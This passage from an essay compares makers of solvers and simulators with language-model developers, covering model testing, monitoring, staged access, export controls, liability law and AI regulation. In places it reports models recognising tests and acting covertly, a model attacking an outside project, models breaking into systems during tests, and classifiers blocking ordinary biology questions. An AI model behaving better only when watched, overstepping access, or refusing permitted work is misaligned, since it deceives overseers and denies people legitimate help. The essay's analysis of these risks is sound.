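When a SAT solver finds a solution, anyone can check it by putting the values back into the formula. The answer "no solution" is harder to check, so many solvers also produce a certificate, like the 200-terabyte one for Pythagorean triples. Take the school whose three exams all clash with each other. Its six conditions are

a or b, b or c, a or c,
not a or not b, not b or not c, not a or not c.

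A certificate can rely on a single rule. If one condition contains a variable and another contains its opposite, the solver may merge the two and drop that variable. Merging "a or b" with "not b or not c" gives "a or not c", and merging that with "a or c" gives a. Since a must be true, the conditions in the second row make b and c false, which contradicts "b or c". A short, simple program can confirm that every step follows the rule, so the user doesn't have to trust the much more complicated solver.

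Checking can fail for practical reasons. Whenever Janota and Olšák's agent-written solver reported that a problem had no solution, it produced a proof for Lean to check. In the main version, Lean confirmed 285 proofs but could not finish checking nearly 3,900 others, largely because of time and memory limits. They found no incorrect proofs, but for most of these problems the user would still have had to trust the solver.

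Engineers validate a simulator by comparing its predictions with experiments. Suppose a laboratory pulls on the steel bar from the earlier example and measures a stretch of 0.51 mm at 10 kN and 1.01 mm at 20 kN. The simple spring program predicts 0.50 and 1.00, so it is accurate to within 2%. The experiments validate the program up to 20 kN. An engineer who needs answers at 30 kN, where the steel deforms permanently, has to add that behaviour to the program and test it again.

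The maker can't learn from either procedure what the answer is for. The certificate for the exams would work equally well for three radio stations, and a validated impact simulator is as reliable for a bomb as for a car. Validation even makes the simulator more useful to a weapons designer. But makers can foresee kinds of use. A company that sells programs for hypersonic flight knows that some of its likely customers design missiles, even if it can't predict which ones.

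### What tests of a language model can miss

The maker of a language model doesn't fully know in advance what the model will be able to do. The maker chooses the data and the training method, then has to test the finished model. No certificate can prove that a model won't help a novice build a weapon, because nobody can write that condition as a formula.

Testing can miss rare failures. Suppose a developer sends a model 3,000 dangerous requests and it refuses them all. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the developer can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. But even at a rate of 1 in 10,000, a million such requests from users would produce about 100 dangerous answers. The calculation also assumes that the test requests resemble real ones and that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

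The second assumption is doubtful. In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment tests were, since a model that notices a test may behave better than usual. In the limitations of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes and may be better at acting covertly.

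METR's staff then reviewed parts of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. That reason will weaken as models improve. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not remove anything from it.

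METR had much more access for a second review, on the risk from models that automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A maker and a well-informed outsider can therefore disagree about whether a model has reached a given level of ability, even after months of internal use.

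Such disagreements arise partly because the methods are new. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

These limits support the equal-treatment argument less than they may seem to. A maker can wrongly conclude that a model is safe, but tests can still reveal dangers. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own tests showed Claude Fable 5 could give "significant uplift" to someone trying to make a biological weapon. A company with that result can foresee serious misuse, even though it can't predict who will attempt it.

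### How much of the purpose is visible

Most people run solvers on their own computers, so the maker sees nothing. A company that offered a solver over the internet would receive only a formula, perhaps with 10,000 unnamed variables. A simulator's input reveals more. A specialist might recognise the mesh of a car door, and a simulation of air at several times the speed of sound has few everyday uses. But customers usually run simulators on their own machines too, and the vendor may know only the name on the licence, which could be a reseller's.

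Users of a language model explain the task in words. Someone who wants a lighter bracket might write that it is for a shelf, whereas the formula given to a solver contains only a thickness and some numbers. The description spares the user from specifying the problem formally, and it tells the company hosting the model something about the task's purpose. That company can also see the account's other requests and sometimes who is paying.

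The best-known objection comes from Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*. They point out that a phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful link, can look exactly like an ordinary email. The harm is in the linked page, which the model has no access to. To refuse every phishing email, a model would have to refuse to write any email. Likewise, most questions a bioterrorist would ask are about biology in general, so a model guaranteed never to help one would have to refuse all bioengineering requests. They compare trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build Felten's impossible computer.

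They are right that the wording of a request often doesn't reveal its purpose, and users can also lie about it. But their argument is mainly about what a model can decide from a single request. They accept that a host can monitor requests and identify malicious users afterwards, and consider this far easier than building safety into the model. An investigator can look at hundreds of requests from one account, and sometimes at the attack that followed. The prospect of losing an account or being prosecuted may also deter some people.

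Reviewing an account's history can greatly reduce false alarms, as an invented example shows. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, 100 of which belong to people planning serious harm. A filter that reads single requests flags 90% of those accounts and, by mistake, 1% of the others. It flags 90 dangerous accounts and about 100,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in 1,000 of the flagged accounts is dangerous. Now suppose a review of each flagged account's history keeps 90% of the dangerous accounts and only 0.1% of the harmless ones. That leaves 81 dangerous accounts and about 100 harmless ones. People could investigate these, though software would have to do most of the history reviews.

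Real cases are less clear-cut, because the people deciding don't know which accounts are dangerous. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported developing biological weapons. The physician Gounder notes in *Anthropic report* (2026) that the company blocked this work voluntarily. Her wording leaves open what the scientists intended, whereas the headline of Campbell's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* (2026) suggests that the purpose was known. The cases are good evidence that a host can notice worrying work, which no solver's maker could have done from a formula, but they don't show how many similar users Anthropic missed.

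A host can also miss incidents in its own records. When Anthropic looked for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests, it first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three. It had overlooked a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the omission while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth case. It later searched 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those.

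The maker of a hosted model can often tell harmful uses from harmless ones better than other toolmakers can, although it will make many mistakes. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, similarly argues that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system around it or where people use it.

### Refusals, monitoring and access

A developer can train a model to decline certain requests, or run a classifier, a smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and flags risky ones. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, an older and less capable model answers instead. At the launch in June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average, and acknowledged that some of the flagged requests were harmless.

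Companies report few figures on how well refusals work, and those figures tend to be narrow. When Fable 5 returned in July after the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw it, a new classifier blocked the technique that had prompted the withdrawal "in over 99% of cases", according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. That is a good result against one known technique, but it doesn't measure how well the classifier would block an unknown one. Skilled and persistent users can defeat any current safeguard at least some of the time.

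Monitoring can catch some misuse that refusals miss, and monitors can also use the record of refused requests. One refused request usually means little, but fifty from the same account may justify a closer look. The host can then question the customer, restrict the account or close it.

A host can check customers before they send any requests. It can ask a company to show that it defends computer networks, much as a simulator vendor can check a buyer against a list of restricted organisations. Siemens said it had stopped sales to such buyers, so the third premise was never entirely true of simulators. However, a vendor mostly loses control once it delivers the program, while a host can withdraw access at any time.

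Staged access combines these measures by giving some users more access than others. Anthropic sells the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5 and to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers as Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards in some areas. This partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor. A defender and an attacker may send identical requests for help with a software flaw, but a host that knows who they are can answer them differently. Vetting customers protects less against harm from the system's own actions. For example, AISI was a trusted tester when Mythos 5 attacked an outside project.

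All these measures also depend on the company using them. Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026. Contractors may be less likely than anonymous members of the public to attempt misuse, but for eleven months one large route to the models lacked this safeguard.

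### The cost of refusing legitimate work

Narayanan and Kapoor warned that a model without context would refuse innocent requests, and this happened when Fable 5 launched. Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions, including ordinary ones about symptoms and laboratory results. Constantin reports that some users' sessions stopped in the middle of a task. In August the company rewrote its classifier's rules and cut the number of blocked biology requests by about 85%.

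If 1,000 biology requests had previously triggered the classifier, about 150 would do so after the change. Most of the other 850 were presumably harmless, since Anthropic decided to answer them, but we can't tell from the figure whether the new rules also let through more dangerous requests. Dual-use work in virology and toxicology remained restricted, so researchers in these fields still bear much of the burden, and some of their work protects people. To develop a live vaccine, for example, scientists have to grow the pathogen they want to stop. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom.

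An older model's answer may be good enough for a student but not for a scientist who needs the best available answer. Staged access could help such scientists if the checks are quick and don't exclude people at small or little-known institutions. Solver users are never refused in this way, because a solver has no means of distinguishing work on a vaccine from work on a weapon and runs the same way for both.

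Refusals also cost the company money. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply to a critic in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed strong biological safeguards among the decisions that had been "very costly to us commercially". He said the company had adopted them because of worrying results in uplift trials, and that it had blocked possible attempts at misuse. He was defending his company's record, so he had a reason to emphasise the sacrifice. But a customer who gets too many refusals can easily switch to another model, while preventing an attack mostly benefits people who aren't customers. Companies may therefore refuse less than would be best for the public.

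### Weights that anyone can download

A maker who publishes a model's weights gives up most of these powers. Howard distinguishes release (giving other people the weights and code) from deployment (running a system that uses them). Once the weights are public, the maker has no technical way to limit them to a particular group. The same is true of an open-source solver, and of DYNA3D after Livermore sent out its tapes. None of these makers can recall a copy or see what its owner does with it.

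People who download a model can also retrain it. Howard cites Qwen 2, a Chinese model that repeated its government's position on Taiwan. Other developers used about 0.03% of the original training time to produce a version that called Taiwan a sovereign state with a disputed status. Howard regards this as a benefit for users who don't want propaganda. But people can also retrain a model to remove its refusals, and a classifier on the maker's servers can't screen a copy running on somebody else's. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did, gives longer-lasting but still incomplete protection.

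Publishing an open-source solver gives up little control, because it has no safeguards to remove and its maker could hardly have distinguished between uses. The maker of a capable language model gives up much more control by publishing it, because it could otherwise have monitored accounts and refused some requests. But publication also lets researchers study the model, keep their data private and do legitimate work that a hosted model would refuse.

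Some control over a published model can remain if another company hosts it. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, should have to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. But a person who runs the model on their own computer has no host, so in that case the third premise is as true of a language model as of a solver.

The maker decides whether to publish, based on tests that may have missed something. Anthropic tightened some of Fable 5's safeguards in July and loosened others in August, and both changes reached every user. If the maker of a downloadable model discovers a dangerous ability after release, it can publish a safer version, but it can't make anyone delete the old one.

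## How law treats makers of simulators, solvers and other computing tools

The fourth premise of the equal-treatment argument is that the law does not regulate makers of solvers and simulators for how general their tools are. This is mostly right, and under some rules generality even counts in a tool's favour. But governments regulate some of these makers on other grounds, such as what a program is designed to do or who is buying it.

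### Software designed for missiles

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an agreement among 35 countries to limit the spread of missiles and drones that could carry weapons of mass destruction. Each member uses its own laws to control exports of the equipment and software on a shared list, the *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024). Item 16 covers software "specially designed" to model or simulate certain large rockets and drones, such as those that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. The modelling includes analysis of airflow and heat.

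Under the MTCR, an item is "specially designed" for a missile only if it has no other function or use. Item 16 therefore covers a program that can only calculate how a ballistic missile's warhead heats up as it re-enters the atmosphere. It does not cover a finite element simulator that car makers also use, even if the simulator calculates the warhead's temperature just as well.

Other items on the list use broader terms. "Designed or modified" covers products made fit for one application, even if they have others. "Usable for" covers anything suitable for a purpose, whatever its maker intended. If Item 16 used "usable for", it would cover much of the simulation software that ordinary engineers use. The list also exempts general-purpose, mass-market software that customers can buy from stock and install themselves, and software that anyone may pass on without restriction. DYNA3D met that last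 condition once Livermore released it.

American rules draw a similar line. Richardson writes in *Beware the real export compliance challenges of simulation software* that an industrial simulator is often on no control list, because it simply turns the customer's data into mathematical output. He contrasts this with software specially designed to predict heat, mechanical behaviour and combustion in aircraft gas-turbine engines, which has its own entry on the US list.

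Since 2013 the American definition of "specially designed" has worked in two stages, which BIS calls "catch" and "release". The catch is broad, but the release exempts software from the control if its maker developed it for general purposes, with no particular product in mind.

If the company with the warhead program extended it to space capsules returning to Earth, it could argue that Item 16 no longer applied, even though the program would be just as useful to a missile designer. But a broader rule would require governments to license a lot of ordinary engineering software.

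A vendor can also break the law by helping a customer use a program that is not itself controlled. Richardson points out that customers often ask the developer to prepare their data or interpret the results. If the data describe a weapon and the customer is foreign, an American developer may be providing a "defence service" that needs government approval. The developer may not notice, because the software processes the data for a tank and a tractor in the same way. In such cases the law regulates help with specification but not the simulator itself.

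No rule appears to single out general SMT solvers. A solver that checks circuits and timetables doesn't count as "specially designed" for missiles under the MTCR's definition. The nearest entry on the US export control list covers software that uses mathematical techniques to prove programs correct and is designed for programs with more than 500,000 instructions. That entry mainly restricts exports to heavily sanctioned countries. American export rules also generally exempt published open-source software, such as Z3 and cvc5.

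### Speed limits for computers

Governments have regulated general-purpose computers more directly than general-purpose software. In the 1990s the United States required export licences for computers above a certain speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). This is a machine's theoretical maximum speed, not its speed on any particular program. In January 1996 the government divided countries into four tiers, as GAO's *National Security Issues and Foreign Availability for High Performance Computer Exports* (1998) describes.

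| Tier | Examples | When an exporter needed a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan | Never |
| 2 | Much of Latin America and South-East Asia | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, Russia, India | From 2,000 MTOPS for military or weapons-related buyers, and above 7,000 for civilian ones |
| 4 | Iran, Iraq, Libya | The government essentially prohibited exports |

A company could therefore sell a 5,000-MTOPS computer to a Chinese bank without a licence, but needed one to sell it to a Chinese missile laboratory. The limit applied to a general capability, whatever the machine was designed for, and the dual system for tier 3 also took the user into account.

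Buyers could get around the limit by linking many computers into a cluster that shares the work. A laboratory that bought 20 unrestricted machines of 5,000 MTOPS each and could use 70% of their combined capacity would have 70,000 MTOPS. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) reports that people had already built clusters of about that size from readily available parts when the limit for China and Russia was 28,000 MTOPS. One Indian computer facility that advertised such clusters was on the Entity List.

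Clusters were imperfect substitutes. Officials at Los Alamos told GAO that a cluster was harder to operate than to build, because without the vendor's software people had to schedule hundreds of separate problems by hand. The control could still slow a weapons programme and add to its work, even if it couldn't prevent the programme from getting the computing power.

Faster chips did even more to weaken the limits. The government kept raising them, as *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) describes. In 1992 exporters needed a licence for any computer above 195 MTOPS. By 2002 they could sell machines of up to 190,000 MTOPS to China without an individual licence, nearly a thousand times as much. The government reportedly made the last increase because a popular kind of server could reach 190,000 MTOPS with 32 of Intel's new chips. By 2004 most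 new desktop computers had between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so under the 1996 limits an exporter would have needed a licence to sell one to a Chinese military buyer.

The government also had trouble finding out where the computers went. Russia got 16 IBM machines without the required licences and installed them at the laboratory where the Soviet Union had designed its hydrogen bomb. After two years of negotiations, Russia agreed to move the machines to a commercial computing centre in the same town. In 2002 an official testified that American inspectors had a backlog of about 700 checks on exported computers, though some of those computers were no longer advanced enough to need a licence.

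By January 2001 President Clinton supported ending the controls because he saw no meaningful standard for them, but a 1998 law required him to keep them. In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about 40 countries coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods, replaced MTOPS with a measure based on more precise arithmetic. This addressed some technical complaints, but any fixed limit on computing speed still goes out of date as chips improve.

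### Three premises for an effective control

*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) concluded that governments could not effectively control exports of some computers. *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998) applied the three premises described earlier, about the need for fast computers, the expertise of countries of concern and the control of access. It concluded that controls on fast computers were still viable, but much weaker than in the past.

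Even that verdict relied on limited evidence about the second premise. According to GAO, Goodman and his co-authors said that neither they nor the government knew enough to judge which countries could use fast computers productively for particular military purposes. The Energy Department's 1998 findings on nuclear programmes filled only part of this gap.

The premises also help explain why nobody controls general SMT solvers. Many countries have people who can use one, so a control would meet the second premise. But few security problems are known to require a solver, and anyone can download a good one. If a government restricted the next version of Z3, foreign weapons laboratories would keep using the copies they already had, and the restriction would mostly inconvenience chip designers.

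### Controls on customers and uses

Some exports need a licence even when the product is on no control list. American rules generally require one if the exporter knows that the buyer will use the product, however ordinary, to develop missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Exporters also need licences to supply organisations on the Entity List. These rules are called end-use and end-user controls because they depend on what a product will be used for or who receives it.

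Cadence Design Systems, a Californian company that makes software and hardware for designing chips, agreed to plead guilty and pay over $140 million for breaching US export controls. In February 2015 the US government put China's National University of Defence Technology (NUDT) on the Entity List for using American parts in supercomputers believed to support simulations of nuclear explosions. Cadence's export control officer told staff about the listing the same day. The US Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million* reports that Cadence and its Chinese subsidiary nevertheless kept supplying the university through Central South CAD Center, an alias for NUDT, at least 59 times by September 2020.

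Some employees hid what was happening from the company's compliance staff. In May 2015 the head of sales in China told colleagues to use the alias in English and write the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". Employees also installed hardware on the university's campus. In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million in criminal and civil penalties.

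Ansys said it had no records of sales to the same university, whereas prosecutors had emails and contracts showing that people at Cadence knew who the customer was. But a maker that avoids learning about its customers might escape punishment more easily than one that keeps good records, which is the incentive Stewart criticised.

Chip-design software is another test of how far governments will go in controlling a tool that many ordinary companies use. The packages include circuit simulators and SAT solvers, so a rule about chip design can restrict a solver as part of a larger product. In August 2022 the United States began to control software specially designed for chips with gate-all-around transistors, a new type. As usual, the rule restricted a narrow group of tools.

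In May 2025 the Commerce Department went much further. It notified Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, the three largest suppliers, by letter that they needed licences to sell chip-design software to China. It withdrew the requirement in early July, as the United States and China eased a trade dispute.

The three premises support this control more strongly than they support controls on solvers or desktop computers. Engineers can't design an advanced chip without such software, China has plenty of capable engineers, and three companies supply most of the market. Customers also depend on updates and technical support, which a vendor can stop. But the government withdrew the control quickly, which suggests that it was also using the licences as a bargaining tool, so the episode is weak evidence of how dangerous it thought the software was.

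Chip-design companies are still trying to expand in China. Synopsys planned to work with Chinese language-model developers on AI versions of its tools for Chinese customers, according to a Nikkei Asia report relayed in October by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *新思科技拟寻求与中国AI实验室合作，在华加速芯片设计* (2026). Synopsys had just agreed to build a specialised model with OpenAI to automate chip design. A regulator who wanted to treat chip-design software and language models separately would have trouble classifying such products.

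A new American rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It restricts exports of advanced chips to foreign data centres that supply large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate their customers' identity and ownership. The licence requirement doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, because BIS does not consider them the same threat. The rule also affects chip designers, because factories will have fewer ways to show that a chip from an unapproved designer is not restricted, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

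The rule reflects a change in how people get computing power. The seller lost control of the IBM machines once they arrived in Russia, but a data centre that rents out computing time can cut off a customer, as can the host of a language model.

### Encryption and intrusion software

Encryption export rules are the best counterexample to the fourth premise, because they restricted widely used software on the basis of what it could do. For much of the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition. Companies could usually export products with 40-bit keys, which allow about 1.1 trillion possible keys. In January 1997 a graduate student, Ian Goldberg, used about 250 university computers to break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 128-bit key would have taken 2⁸⁸ times as long to break.

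The restrictions were hard to justify on security grounds, since foreign programmers could write strong encryption themselves. Oddly, an American could export a printed book containing encryption code but needed a licence to export the same code on a disk. Supporters of PGP, a popular encryption program, printed its code as a book, shipped it abroad and scanned it back into a computer.

In January 2000 the US government allowed most commercial encryption products to be exported at any key length after a technical review, and greatly relaxed the rules for open-source code. But many programs kept the weak export setting for compatibility, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could force some browsers and websites to use it. The export rules had made ordinary users less secure, including Americans whom the government had meant to protect.

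A later control went wrong because of its wording. In 2013 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to restrict products that create, deliver or control "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's defences to take data or run an outsider's instructions. They were worried about companies that sold surveillance tools to repressive governments. But security researchers write and share similar code to demonstrate flaws so that they get fixed. When the United States proposed its version in 2015, Google warned that it might need thousands of licences to do this work across borders.

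The US government withdrew the proposal and asked the other members to change the agreement. In 2017 the members exempted the disclosure of vulnerabilities and the response to cyberattacks. The United States adopted a rule in 2021, and BIS expected the rule to have minimal impact because its scope was limited.

Both retreats support a modest version of Howard's complaint, since rules for general software can burden many harmless users. But they don't show that every such rule must fail. The encryption rules tried to withhold from foreigners something they could already make, and the intrusion-software rule improved after governments listened to the people it affected.

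### Liability for what customers do

Export rules apply before a sale, but courts may also have to decide after it whether a maker should pay for harm a customer has done. In the United States, the best-known ruling on general-purpose tools comes from copyright law. Film studios sued Sony over the Betamax, an early home video recorder, because customers were copying television programmes. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four, holding that a maker of copying equipment is not liable for its customers' infringement if the product is capable of substantial lawful uses. Most owners were recording programmes to watch later, which the Court considered lawful.

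Ochoa recounts in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the justices first voted five to four against Sony, before Justice O'Connor changed her mind. He also notes that the Court borrowed the rule from patent law, which protects sellers of ordinary goods with substantial lawful uses but not sellers of parts specially made for infringement. The MTCR draws a similar line between general simulators and missile software.

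In 2005 the Supreme Court limited the protection in a case against Grokster, whose software let people share files. The software had lawful uses, but the Court held that anyone who distributes a product with the aim of promoting infringement is liable for the infringement that results. Grokster had tried to attract former users of Napster, a service courts had effectively closed for helping people share music illegally. It also earned more from advertising when people used the software more, and it had made no effort to filter out infringing files, though the Court said the lack of filters would not have been enough by itself to make it liable.

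The Supreme Court narrowed liability again in March 2026, when it ruled unanimously for Cox, an internet provider that Sony and other music companies had sued. The music companies had sent Cox more than 163,000 notices of suspected infringement over two years, during which Cox closed 32 accounts for repeated infringement and hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills. A jury had awarded the companies $1 billion. Seven justices held that a provider is liable only if it encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it, and that knowing some customers would infringe is not enough.

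Ochoa objects that the majority overlooked the difference between a product and a service. Sony sold a recorder and had no further contact with the buyer, whereas Cox could learn that a particular customer was infringing and end that customer's service. A solver installed on a customer's own computer differs in the same way from one that a company runs for its customers online. Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed with the result but would have left open liability for aiding and abetting, which requires intent to help the wrongdoer succeed.

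The ruling in Cox applies only to copyright, but Ochoa expects defendants to rely on it in trademark cases. Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins in ISP Copyright Liability* describes possible implications for generative AI services. Those implications would concern copying by users, so a court would need another legal basis to decide who should pay for an injury or a cyberattack.

The Supreme Court's 2025 ruling on gun makers has more to do with physical harm. Mexico sued seven American manufacturers, alleging that they had helped dealers sell guns illegally to traffickers working for drug cartels, and the Court unanimously rejected the claim. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reproduces much of Justice Kagan's opinion, which applies the general principle that an ordinary merchant doesn't become liable for every crime committed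 with its goods, even if it knows some customers will misuse them.

The opinion contrasts this with a 1943 case in which a mail-order pharmacy supplied morphine to a doctor who was dealing it illegally. An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. This doctor bought at least 5,000 half-grain tablets a month, or at least 300 times as much morphine. The pharmacy gave him special discounts and pressed him to buy more, although the authorities had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were buying from it. The Court upheld the pharmacy's conviction because the pharmacy had actively joined in a particular customer's crime. A simulator vendor that sought business from a customer it knew to be building illegal weapons would be in a similar position, however many lawful customers it had.

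The principle about merchants comes from general law on aiding and abetting, so it applies well beyond guns. But Mexico also had to overcome a 2005 statute that protects the gun industry from most lawsuits over criminal misuse, including most negligence claims. Makers of solvers and simulators have no such statute. A victim could therefore sue a vendor for failing to take reasonable care, even if the vendor never meant to help anyone commit a crime. The victim would still have to show that the vendor owed them a duty of care and that its carelessness caused the harm, which would be difficult if a customer had bought an ordinary simulator and then spent years building a weapon.

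## Whether makers of machine learning should be treated differently

Most people on both sides of this dispute accept that governments should regulate some uses of AI. They disagree about whether duties should fall only on those who put a general model to a particular use, or also on the company that made the model.

### Regulating applications

In June 2024 Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team, argued for regulating applications by comparing AI to an electric motor. A motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. A government can set safety standards for blenders, but the motor's maker can't guarantee that nobody will use it in a bomb. Ng concluded that safety is a property of applications, not of technologies. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, added that if developers were liable for bad uses of basic technology, they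 would stop developing it.

Howard argues that the harm a model does has little to do with its size. One of his examples is Australia's Robodebt scheme, in which a simple calculation led the government to demand money from welfare recipients who didn't owe it. A rule for large models would not have covered it. He adds that lawmakers already know how to regulate deployed systems, which people can test and subject to human oversight and appeals.

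In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. They would put most defences against misuse outside the model, for example by using email filters and browser warnings to counter phishing. They also argue that restricting powerful models to a few companies makes society more fragile, since a failure at one company could affect everyone. But slow adoption by organisations gives little protection against a single attacker, who can start using a new model the day it comes out.

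Howard's proposal is stricter than its slogan sounds, because he counts a company as deploying a model when it runs the model for customers or for its own staff. Anthropic deploys Fable 5 by that definition, so a law on deployment would apply to Anthropic. The two sides disagree most about models that a company publishes for others to run, and about duties that begin before anyone uses the model.

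### Regulating developers

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues, is an influential defence of such duties. It argues that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that misuse of a deployed model is hard to prevent, and that abilities spread quickly once a model exists. It proposes safety standards, registration and reporting, and possibly licences. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, goes further and argues that developers of the most capable models should have to show that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits.

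The best reply to Ng is that rules for applications only work on people who obey them. A blender company will follow safety standards, but someone planning an attack will ignore the rules, so the developer may be the last law-abiding party able to prevent the harm. A motor's maker is sometimes in that position too, but it can't see what a buyer does with the motor, whereas a company that hosts a model can read the requests users send.

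### The dispute over SB 1047

California's SB 1047 is a test case for these arguments. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) analyses an early version, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with similar performance. A developer had to determine whether it could rule out "hazardous capabilities", meaning that its model could enable mass-casualty weapons, enable cyberattacks doing at least $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure, or do that much damage by acting alone in ways that would be criminal for a human. If it couldn't rule them out, the developer needed safeguards, including a way to shut the model down, and could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

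Howard replied that nobody can ensure that an AI model won't be used for blackmail, just as nobody can ensure that pen and paper won't be. He argued that developers could never publish a powerful model if they had to prove it safe first. Supporters could fairly answer that the bill counted a capability as hazardous only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model", and few attacks would be much harder without a pen. The bill also required reasonable precautions rather than a guarantee.

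Howard's objection about downloadable models was stronger. The bill counted abilities that appeared only after outside experts had retrained the model, and a developer can't put safeguards on copies it no longer controls. The legislature later softened the bill. The final version applied only to models that also cost more than $100 million to train, and it treated a model as new if somebody retrained it with more than 3 × 10^25 operations.

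Industry groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the threshold would be obsolete within a year and that small models can be riskier than large ones. Another group, Chamber of Progress, called the threats "speculative fiction". The committee replied that leading researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their signatures made it harder to claim that only outsiders were worried, though they don't prove that the risk is real.

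Solvers came closer to falling under the bill than either side seems to have noticed. The bill defined an AI model as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. An SMT solver or a simulator arguably does that. The condition about computing used in training kept them out, since nobody trains a conventional solver.

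Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings.

### Laws and proposals

Since then, lawmakers have mostly chosen transparency over permission.

| Law | What triggers the main duties | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
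| EU AI Act, duties in effect since August 2025 | A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations, or one that the European Commission designates | Evaluate the model, reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the model from theft |
| California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026 | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations, with the fullest duties for developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, and report critical incidents, usually within 15 days |
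| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report an incident |

None of these laws requires a developer to get a licence before releasing a model. SB 53 also takes a version of marginal risk into account. It doesn't count a model's output as a catastrophic risk if people can get substantially the same information from a public source other than a foundation model (a large model with many uses).

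Three major proposals were pending in the US Congress on 4 December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

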